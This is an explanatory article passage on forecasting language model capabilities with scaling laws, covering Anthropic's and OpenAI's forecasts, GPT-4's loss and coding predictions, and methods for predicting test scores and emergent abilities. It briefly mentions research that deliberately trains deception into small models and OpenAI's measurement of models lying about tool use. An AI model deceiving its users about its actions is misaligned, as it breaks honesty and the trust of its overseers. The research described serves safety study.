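1. **Budgeting.** The developer estimates the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can achieve, then uses the estimate to forecast costs and allocate resources.
2. **Looking for new capabilities.** The developer judges whether scale alone might unlock something that does not work in smaller models.
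3. **Testing other improvements.** A new network design may help small models but not large ones. If its benefit disappears with scale, the developer can put staff time into scaling instead.
4. **Debugging.** If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, the developer looks for faults that get worse with scale, such as rounding errors, bad data or failing hardware.
5. **Comparing models of different sizes.** A better method might be worth the same as making the model 10% larger, in which case the developer can choose between the two.

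All five are planning uses, and none mentions danger. But the second requires knowing what the next model will be able to do that the current one can't, which a safety team would also want to know. Ganguli's team present it as a way to forecast progress and "tackle more ambitious problems". They don't explain how to make such forecasts reliably, and their own examples of abrupt jumps suggest that this is often difficult.

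The team claims more broadly that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. A company funding speculative research usually doesn't know how much it will spend or what it will get. With a scaling law, it can estimate the cost of reaching a given loss. Customers don't pay for low loss itself, so to estimate the return, the company also needs to find a valuable product whose quality improves smoothly as loss falls.

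A company can make this calculation even if it can't predict particular capabilities. Suppose a search company expects a larger model to improve the results for three queries in every hundred. It doesn't need to know which three, since its revenue depends on the total. Ganguli and colleagues make this point about search, software development and other applications where a company's return depends on average performance across many tasks. A safety team can't rely on averages, because it needs to know about particular capabilities.

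### A forecast that advised against spending

To show how a company might make such a calculation, Ganguli's team tested whether language models could recommend films. They used a public collection of one million ratings, in which about 6,000 people had scored about 4,000 films from 1 to 5. The team held back 1% of the ratings and asked the models to predict them.

Each prompt gave a person's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 earlier ratings, then named a new film. The team calculated the model's prediction by averaging the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, a model that gave a 10% chance to a score of 2, 20% to 3, 40% to 4 and 30% to 5 would predict 3.9. The team measured the typical size of the errors with a standard formula that gives large errors more weight.

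| Method | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Predicting from average ratings | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

The error fell smoothly as the models grew, but the largest model's error was still 0.12 points higher than that of the best specialised system. That gap was as large as the improvement from the smallest model to the largest. By extending the trend, the team calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, to close the gap.

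That exact number is unreliable because it lies so far beyond the data. The practical conclusion is much more reliable, because even a model a tenth of that size would have been far too expensive to use for recommending films. The team concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the cost even then. They added that this could change if someone fine-tuned a model for the task or found a better algorithm.

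In this case the forecast was a reason not to spend money. A company can use scaling laws to rule out unpromising projects as well as to choose promising ones. But it may then spend the savings on another model, so ruling out one project doesn't necessarily slow AI development overall.

### Did predictability speed up development?

The clearest evidence that Anthropic's 2022 paper presented prediction as a safety tool is the company's 2023 statement that scaling laws partly justified training GPT-3. A footnote adds that the team also wanted AI systems that could read and write, because it would be easier to experiment with teaching human values to such systems. People who led the work wrote this account, but they did so about three years after GPT-3 appeared, and they don't say how much each reason mattered.

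The scaling laws available at the time also left a lot of uncertainty about GPT-3. OpenAI had fitted them to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The laws suggested that loss would keep falling at that scale, but nobody could use them to predict that GPT-3 would learn to add three-digit numbers.

The journalist Karen Hao gives a fuller history in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI. By her account, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, and Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to use all of them at once for a single model. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a large number. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some argued that scaling up gradually would be more scientific and predictable.

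OpenAI's leaders supported Amodei for different reasons. Hao reports that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible. Amodei wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over its competitors. Scaling laws may have made the bet easier to defend, but by Hao's account many people inside the company still saw it as a bet.

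In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, Gwern recalls that the model was over ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and that most people, Gwern included, were surprised when the extra size did not bring diminishing returns. OpenAI had published its scaling laws four months before it announced GPT-3, but they evidently had not convinced most outside observers.

Ganguli and colleagues also found that, between GPT-3's announcement in May 2020 and January 2022, organisations announced nine more language models with 100 to 530 billion parameters. The models came from the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel, and most appeared in a burst that began about a year after GPT-3. The count leaves out models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because their size is hard to compare.

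The burst is consistent with scaling laws having encouraged investment, but it fits other explanations equally well. Companies could read OpenAI's scaling laws from January 2020 and see what GPT-3 could do from May, so the dates can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the demonstration. The paper takes the count as a sign of strong economic incentives to build large models and prestige incentives to announce them. Large models help an organisation recruit researchers, sell its other services and appeal to national pride. Anthropic's September 2022 summary for policymakers is more definite, and attributes the growing number of developers to AI development becoming less uncertain.

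The earlier history suggests that evidence of predictable scaling was not enough on its own to make a company rush to build a very large model. Baidu's researchers published smooth scaling curves in 2017, but Baidu announced a model of GPT-3's size only at the end of 2021, after a competitor had built one. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Baidu's researchers measured the effect of data more than that of very large models, and their curves showed little about what a larger language model would be useful for.

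Hao's account of other companies supports the same conclusion. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, but Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders showed little interest. Chinese companies treated large models as one research project among many. The scaling laws had been public for almost three years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Hao, most of these companies changed course only after ChatGPT became hugely popular.

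Nobody has measured how much later GPT-3 or its competitors would have arrived without scaling laws, and probably nobody can. The laws probably helped a small group at OpenAI justify an unusually large training run. Executives elsewhere seem to have been persuaded more by working models and paying customers. Once companies had decided to invest heavily, scaling laws would have helped all of them spend the money more efficiently, and the evidence for that use is much stronger.

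### Anthropic's safety aims in 2023

A year after the paper, Anthropic described a plan for turning prediction into a safety tool. The company was concerned that advanced models might develop harmful tendencies, such as deception, that smaller ones lacked. It proposed deliberately training these tendencies into models too weak to be dangerous and studying them there. "In the best case", the research would produce detailed quantitative models of how the tendencies vary with scale, so that developers could anticipate a sudden dangerous change.

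Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who had led the scaling-law research at OpenAI, repeated this aim to the US Senate in December 2023. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) used almost the same sentence but left out the words "in the best case". He discussed "Predictability and Surprise", which he co-wrote, separately, as research on the potential social impact of AI. He described it as showing how people might misuse surprising capabilities and did not present it as a forecasting method.

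The plan has a difficulty that ordinary loss forecasts don't. A developer who fits a scaling law trains the small models with the same recipe as the large one. Anthropic proposed to train deception into small models on purpose, whereas the worry about large models is that it might develop unintentionally. How a deliberately trained tendency changes with model size may not show when an unintended one will appear. Anthropic also said that it would not run these experiments on models capable of serious harm, so any forecast for those models, which matter most, would have to extrapolate beyond the tested sizes.

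In the same 2023 document, Anthropic said it had found it "very difficult" to predict even how AI systems would behave in the near future, and thought that predicting their safety was probably harder still. Kaplan's statement to the Senate doesn't include this admission.

Anthropic did make a rough forecast of general progress. It estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and guessed that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further thousandfold increase over the next five years. Many of its staff felt that this could bring human-level performance on most tasks, since a 250-fold increase had produced the large improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

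Scaling laws support only one part of that forecast, the assumption that models will keep improving. The step from more compute to human-level performance rests on the staff's impressions of earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this step required intuition. The forecast is also too general for a security team to use to predict when a model will gain a specific capability.

Anthropic knew that safety research could speed up AI development. It said it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. The 2022 paper had nevertheless explained how developers use scaling laws to plan and justify large models. Most of that information was already public, so publishing it probably made little difference, but the paper shows how hard it is to discuss prediction as a safety problem without also describing its commercial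 value.

In November 2023 Amodei told governments how Anthropic planned to handle the uncertainty. According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, AI's general improvement is predictable, but when it will gain specific skills, including dangerous ones such as building biological weapons, is very difficult to predict. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly have a rocket booster. Under its new Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would test models for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals as their training compute increased. Regular tests can catch a dangerous ability soon after it appears, but they don't provide the months of notice a developer may need to improve its security.

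## What did OpenAI predict about GPT-4, and when?

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report on 14 March 2023, eight months before Amodei told governments that specific skills are hard to predict. The report describes a test of how well OpenAI could use much smaller models to predict GPT-4's loss and its success at some short programming problems. OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after training began and registered the programming forecasts before training ended. It published both after it knew the results.

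### A run too large to tune

OpenAI says it wanted predictable training mainly because a developer can't train a model as expensive as GPT-4 dozens of times to find good settings, as it could with a small model. OpenAI therefore developed training software and methods that behaved predictably across a wide range of model sizes. Comparing the finished model with the forecast was a way to check that this had worked.

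In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It trained GPT-3.5 as a test run about a year before the launch, then fixed the bugs it found. GPT-4 became the company's first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

In the technical report, OpenAI brought up safety when it moved from predicting loss to predicting capabilities. It wrote that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. In the announcement, it called capability prediction an important part of safety that got too little attention.

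### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same method as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. The extrapolation factor was therefore at least 10,000, compared with about 300 for the Marin Community's registered forecast of Delphi. OpenAI measured the loss on a large body of internal code that it had kept out of the training data, so a model could not do well by memorising it.

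OpenAI says the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", but it provides only a chart and doesn't state the size of the error. A 1% error in loss would probably be hard to see on the chart, but it could correspond to a much larger error in compute.

OpenAI made this forecast after it had built the supercomputer and begun training. It used no partial results from the run, so it could presumably have made the same forecast before the run started. The forecast is good evidence that OpenAI could predict the loss of a very large run, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had a forecast when it decided to pay for the run.

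A forecast made at the start of a training run can still be early enough for safety work. In *Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4*, an outside forecaster notes that GPT-4's training finished in August 2022 and estimates that it took four to seven months. A security team warned at the start would have had most of that time to prepare. However, the team could not have used a forecast of loss on computer code to work out what to prepare for.

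### The programming forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short function in the programming language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed this formula:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, P is a set of problems, and E_P is the average over those problems. OpenAI fitted the positive constants α and k using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm of a pass rate below 100% is negative, so the minus sign makes the left-hand side positive. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 100%.

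Averaging logarithms gives a different result from averaging the pass rates themselves. Suppose a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Its ordinary average is about 25%. The natural logarithms of the two rates are −0.69 and −5.30, which average −3.0, the logarithm of 5%. The table compares this model with two hypothetical improved versions.

| Easier problem | Harder problem | Ordinary average | Pass rate implied by the log measure |
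|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 48% | 7% |

A tenfold improvement on the harder problem barely changes the ordinary average but triples the log measure. Nearly doubling the pass rate on the easier problem changes the average a lot and the log measure very little. Because the log measure counts an improvement from 0.01% to 0.1% as much as one from 10% to 100%, it can show progress while a model still fails almost every time, which would be useful for early warning.

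The same property makes the forecast hard to convert into an ordinary test score. Suppose k is 0.1 and the model in the first row has 1/1,000 of the planned compute. A thousandfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side of the formula, from 3.0 to 1.5, so the implied pass rate rises from 5% to 22%. The forecast would be equally correct if the larger model passed both problems 22% of the time, for an ordinary average of 22%, or if it passed one 99% of the time and the other 5%, for an average of 52%.

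OpenAI reported no forecast of GPT-4's published HumanEval score, which was 67.0%, an ordinary average over the whole test. OpenAI describes this work as predicting "the pass rate" on part of HumanEval, which makes it sound like a forecast of that score.

The forecast covered only part of the test because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the log measure can't be used on problems a model never solves. Very low pass rates also take many attempts to measure, about 10,000 for a single success when the rate is 1 in 10,000. OpenAI limited the method to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, based on how well smaller models had done on them.

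OpenAI plotted the results for the third-easiest group and says its prediction there was very accurate. It says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't say how much worse or why.

One possible reason is that performance on an individual problem sometimes worsens with scale, as OpenAI notes. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 problems. Suppose the forecast was 99% for every problem in the easiest group, and GPT-4 matched it on all but one, which it passed 30% of the time. The log measure for the group would fall to 94%. A single bad result matters more in an easy group because the forecast is so close to 100%.

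For safety, the 15 problems OpenAI left out matter more than the forecast's error on the easiest ones, because small models may fail completely at a dangerous task and OpenAI's method excludes such cases by design. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes how to extend the method to hard problems by sampling until a model succeeds and using the loss on correct answers to help estimate the pass rate. Its HumanEval forecasts were less accurate for one series of models than for another, although forecasting each problem separately helped.

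It is less clear when OpenAI made the programming forecasts than when it made the loss forecast. OpenAI registered them before training finished, using only information available before training started. It could have done so at any point in the run, so we can't tell how much notice a safety team would have had. OpenAI also didn't name any outside body that held the predictions before the results were known.

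### A trend that reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict, and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. The task is to judge whether someone made a good decision, given the odds at the time. Suppose Ana pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100, and loses. Paying was still the right decision, but a model that relies on the outcome will answer that it was wrong.

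The Hindsight Neglect task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy on it had fallen as models grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Someone who extended the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

The example shows how a curve can mislead, but OpenAI doesn't say that it registered a forecast for this task that turned out to be wrong. To estimate how often OpenAI's capability forecasts failed, an outsider would need a list of every forecast the company made, including any it left out of the technical report.

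### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It did not publish the numerical results from the smaller runs or the values of the fitted constants, and nobody else has the internal code on which it measured loss.

Outsiders therefore can't refit the curve, try another formula or drop the largest of the small runs to see whether the forecast changes. They also can't tell how carefully OpenAI tuned the small models. A year after GPT-4's release, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a transparency assessment, still gave the company a score of zero for disclosing the amount of training data.

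The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the *Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4*. If that is right, the largest model in the loss fit used no more than about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute, and the largest model in the programming fit used no more than about 7% of GPT-3's compute.

People used the charts to plan despite the missing data. Slides from Hot Chips (2024), a computer chip conference, reproduce both forecasts, describe returns to scale as predictable, and then discuss the implications for infrastructure.

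### An outsider's forecast

OpenAI published no forecast for the MMLU exam, but someone outside the company did in the blog post *GPT-4 Predictions* in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. Another commentator had declined to give numbers in *gpt-4 prediction*, saying that nobody could do so in a way that was "more than trivially informed".

The outsider worked in three steps:

1. **Compute.** Assuming that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 graphics processors for one to six months gave a middle estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute.
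2. **Loss.** The outsider assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and put them into the published Chinchilla formula. The predicted loss was 1.87 nats.
3. **Test score.** A straight line fitted to the calculated losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models gave a prediction for GPT-4.

The outsider's later review gives the prediction as 79.4%, although a stored copy of the original post has 78.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

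The outsider called the forecast fairly accurate, with an error of about 8% of the true score. A commenter on the *Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4* objected that it implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave, 20.6% compared with 13.6%. The commenter's measure is more informative near the top of a test, where the remaining mistakes matter most. For example, a one-point gain from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors.

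Most of the miss may have come from the first step. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is about four times the outsider's. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens in the outsider's assumptions quadruples the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 1.84 nats. The same straight line gives an MMLU score of about 86% at that loss. The close match to GPT-4's actual score is probably partly luck, since the five models came from several developers and GPT-4's real size is unknown. But it suggests that the outsider's biggest handicap was not knowing OpenAI's training plan.

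The calculation also shows that a small change in loss can change a test score a lot. A change of about 0.03 nats, less than 2% of the loss, moved the predicted score by seven percentage points. The straight line reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77 nats, which is above the formula's floor of 1.69, so it would predict scores above 100% for models with a still lower loss.

The outsider thought that a forecast made in early 2021 would have been nearly as accurate. That seems doubtful, because the Chinchilla formula and two of the five models on the line date from 2022. The actual forecast came about six months after GPT-4 finished training, too late to influence the run.

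OpenAI had better information, including the compute of the large run and a series of models trained by the same method. The outsider had to combine public results from different companies. But the outsider predicted a score that people use to compare models, and published the prediction before the result.

### The promise to register predictions

OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register performance predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Such predictions would have addressed the main weakness in the GPT-4 evidence by showing what a developer expected before training the model.

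OpenAI promised to register predictions but did not explicitly promise to publish them, and it does not appear to have published any by December 2026. It may have registered some privately. The GPT-4 forecasts were also private until the model's release. Outsiders can't learn from private forecasts or count the ones that failed.

GPT-4.5 was an obvious opportunity to register a prediction before training. OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest model yet in its system card, a document about the model's safety testing, and described extensive safety evaluations before deployment. When the model came out, Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude" on the scaling curve, but he was describing a finished model rather than predicting its performance before training.

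*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a 2025 talk about training that model, quotes OpenAI staff as saying that the company's internal code was still their best held-out test. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single repository for a company's code. OpenAI thus seems to have kept using the method behind its GPT-4 loss forecast to help judge its models, even though it did not continue its public capability forecasts.

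GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, so it was a less obvious test of the promise. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a clear test. At its launch, the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called it the company's largest training run (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Clark said that tests monitored during the main stage of training pointed to a larger jump in capabilities than the previous model had brought. OpenAI described those tests only after Astra had finished training.

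The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no compute figure and no forecast made before training. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two months later, also organises its sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities around evaluations of the models.

An earlier forecast could have been valuable for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model reached the Critical level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach this level, then confirmed with further tests that it had. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections.

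OpenAI made that initial judgement after Astra's training had begun. According to the system card, this was soon after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training in response to the incident. OpenAI may have had earlier internal forecasts, but it cites none in either document.

OpenAI has also registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release, such as lying about its use of tools. Researchers took recent conversations with an older model, removed its last reply from each, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the undesirable replies. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the forecasts, and the full paper is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues,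 2026).

Across several releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were much larger. OpenAI registered only its GPT-5.4 predictions in advance. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the method was more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

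These forecasts can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but not whether to train it, because the new model has to exist before it can write the replies. They also cover how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, whereas the 2023 promise was about what future models would be able to do.

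## Can test scores be predicted from smaller models?

Forecasters can often predict a large model's test score to within a few percentage points if the smaller models already score well above chance and the large one is built and trained the same way. They have much more trouble when the smaller models score near zero, which is why OpenAI left the hardest programming problems out of its GPT-4 forecast. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to make forecasts from models that fail a test almost every time. The most accurate method so far is to give the models hints.

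### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Loss gives a model partial credit. If the model raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 2%, its loss falls, even though it would still almost never choose that word. Most tests give credit only for a complete, correct answer.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model needs to get all of them right, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect its chances on the others. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰.

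| Reliability at each step | Tasks completed | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 36% | Under 0.01% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 multiplies the completion rate by 14 but adds only about one percentage point. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 24 points. A developer who tested the model with 0.70 accuracy 100 times would probably see no successes, and couldn't tell it apart from a model that gets each step right only half the time. Real tasks don't follow this calculation exactly, because a model may correct an early mistake, or an early mistake may spoil everything after it.

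Training data also affects scores in ways that a general measure of loss can miss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained one series of models on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, and another on web pages alone. The web-only models stayed at chance on tests of programming and mathematics, although their scores on general questions improved with scale as usual.

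Post-training can make models that started out equal score differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares models straight after the main stage of training with the best post-trained models that used similar compute. The two groups scored about the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but the models without post-training scored far lower on competition mathematics and on following detailed instructions.

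### Are abrupt capabilities an effect of scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. GPT-3's jump in adding three-digit numbers fits their definition.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes their argument that a smooth improvement in a model's probability of reasoning correctly can look like a sudden jump on an all-or-nothing test. The three replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

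Their explanation fully accounts for the 20-step example, in which only the score jumps. A forecaster who could grade each step separately would need only a few dozen attempts to see that the first model got about 70% of steps right, and could then plot the rise to 80% and 90%.

Some jumps remain when researchers change the measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, to copies of models saved partway through training. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others). All three measures began to improve only after the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. Snell,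 Wallace and colleagues, whose forecasting method appears below, found the same pattern on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

The choice of measure therefore explains some jumps but not others. A forecaster mainly needs a measure that starts to change before the test score does, and on some tests the obvious continuous measures don't change any earlier.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 2%, 4% and 8% to the right answer to a question, and 1%, 5% and 6% to the most tempting wrong answer. They spread the rest over words that aren't among the options. The probability of the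 right answer doubles each time, but only the first and third models get the question right.

Schaeffer's team tested for this effect in five families of models and twelve tests. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result correlated with its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. It was above 0.75 for only about 40% when they used the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Converting that share to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further. A continuous measure therefore doesn't make scores easier to predict if it depends on the probabilities of wrong answers and nobody has learned to forecast those.

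### What smoother measures leave unsolved

When every small model fails the test, forecasters can still fit a trend to smoother measures, but they then have to convert the result into a success rate on the whole task. In the 20-step example, a forecaster who predicts a per-step reliability of 0.93 when the true figure is 0.95 will predict a completion rate of 23% instead of 36%. The forecaster also has to know how many steps the task has and whether the model can recover from mistakes.

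Anyone assessing danger needs the conversion, because an attack on a computer network usually does harm only if the whole attack works. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a measure's meaning depends both on how it relates to mastery of the task and on whether it is continuous. Even a low completion rate can matter when attempts take little money or effort. At 1.2%, an attacker would need about 87 attempts on average for one success, which may be practical if failures go unnoticed.

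Another possibility is to look inside the network for signs that an ability is about to appear. Ganguli and colleagues asked in 2022 whether such leading indicators exist, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents one for induction in small models. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Mr Okafor" has appeared once, the model can predict "Okafor" the next time "Mr" appears. Before a model can do this, part of the network has to learn to keep track of the previous token.

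In 30 small language models with identical settings, when that part formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability. The warning typically came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. The forecasting rule also passed preregistered tests on two new set-ups. Its predicted intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs on one and 9 of 10 on the other.

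The researchers designed an artificial language in which tracking the previous token was useful on its own. The simple indicator gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the full ability could not develop, while a version that checked for more of the mechanism gave none. The method works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already understand.

### Fitting scores to compute

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the older, two-stage approach for Llama 3. Meta first trained a series of small models and fitted a straight line linking training compute to the log-probability of the correct answers on a test. It then fitted an S-shaped curve linking that log-probability to accuracy. In this second fit, it also included its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models and so covered higher scores.

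Those older models were trained on a different mix of data and split text into tokens differently, so Meta had to assume that a given log-probability corresponded to the same accuracy for both generations. It illustrated the method on one test, ARC Challenge.

An error in the first stage also carries over into the second, where the S-curve may be steep. Krajewski's team, most of them at Apple, avoided the intermediate step by fitting the score directly to compute:

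−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled scores so that random guessing gives zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming results, but it uses the logarithm of the overall score, so its forecast converts directly into the score developers usually publish.

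A smooth formula like this can produce what looks like a jump. With α = 0.2, a score of 0.3% would rise to 3%, 10%, 23% and 40% with successive tenfold increases in compute. A forecaster could in principle fit the curve to the first two scores and predict the rest, but Krajewski's team left out every model that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because noise in such low scores distorted the fit.

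They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Across twelve tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. When they compared methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, and the two-stage versions had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

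These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a short way. The largest model used roughly an eighth of GPT-3's compute, and the extrapolation factor was 6.7, far below the 300 of Delphi's registered loss forecast. Krajewski and colleagues also note that they tested only one training recipe, that the method is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by test, and that post-training might change the curves.

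### Fitting across public models

Few people outside the largest companies can afford to train big models in a range of sizes, but anyone can look up the scores of models that others have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used these scores in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They assumed that a model's results on many tests reflect a few underlying capabilities, which they estimated from standard test scores.

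The method allows each family of models to turn compute into these capabilities at its own rate, but assumes that the link from capabilities to scores on a new test is the same for all families. A forecaster can therefore fit that link to models from many developers, whereas studies of a single family often have only three to five models, especially when they cover post-training. The method needs capabilities to correlate with one another in a new family much as they do in the old ones, which might not be true of a model whose developer trained it heavily on one kind of task.

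*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the score a developer can reasonably hope for after post-training, given the compute used in the main stage of training. The researchers collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,000 more, released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, with about 98% of the models falling below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

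To see whether the curve would hold for later models, the researchers divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above the earlier curve at the same compute, probably because developers were getting better at training models to reason.

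However, the team checked each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. This tested how well the curve held over time, but not how well it predicted larger models. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. Averaged over the six tests, the S-curve missed its intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points on later models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

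The curve describes the best results other developers have achieved, so a developer with a new technique could exceed it. *Prescriptive Scaling* says the curve would then need refitting. The curve may therefore be more useful for setting a budget than for anticipating danger.

### Bringing the jump forward

All of these methods work best once some models have begun to succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when models would begin to succeed, using only models that still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and that using more examples lowers that scale further.

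They described the jump with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss after the main stage of training, and B is the score it would get by guessing. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A as the loss falls further. The aim is to find E for a model that has had no fine-tuning and sees only a few examples in its prompt.

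To do so, the team fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the way that E moved:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

As an invented example with α = 1, suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 nats after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, 2.1 after 2,000 and 2.0 after 500. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1 nats. Extending the line to the five examples in an ordinary prompt gives a threshold of 1.67 nats. The developer can then use a scaling law for loss to work out how large a model must be to reach that level.

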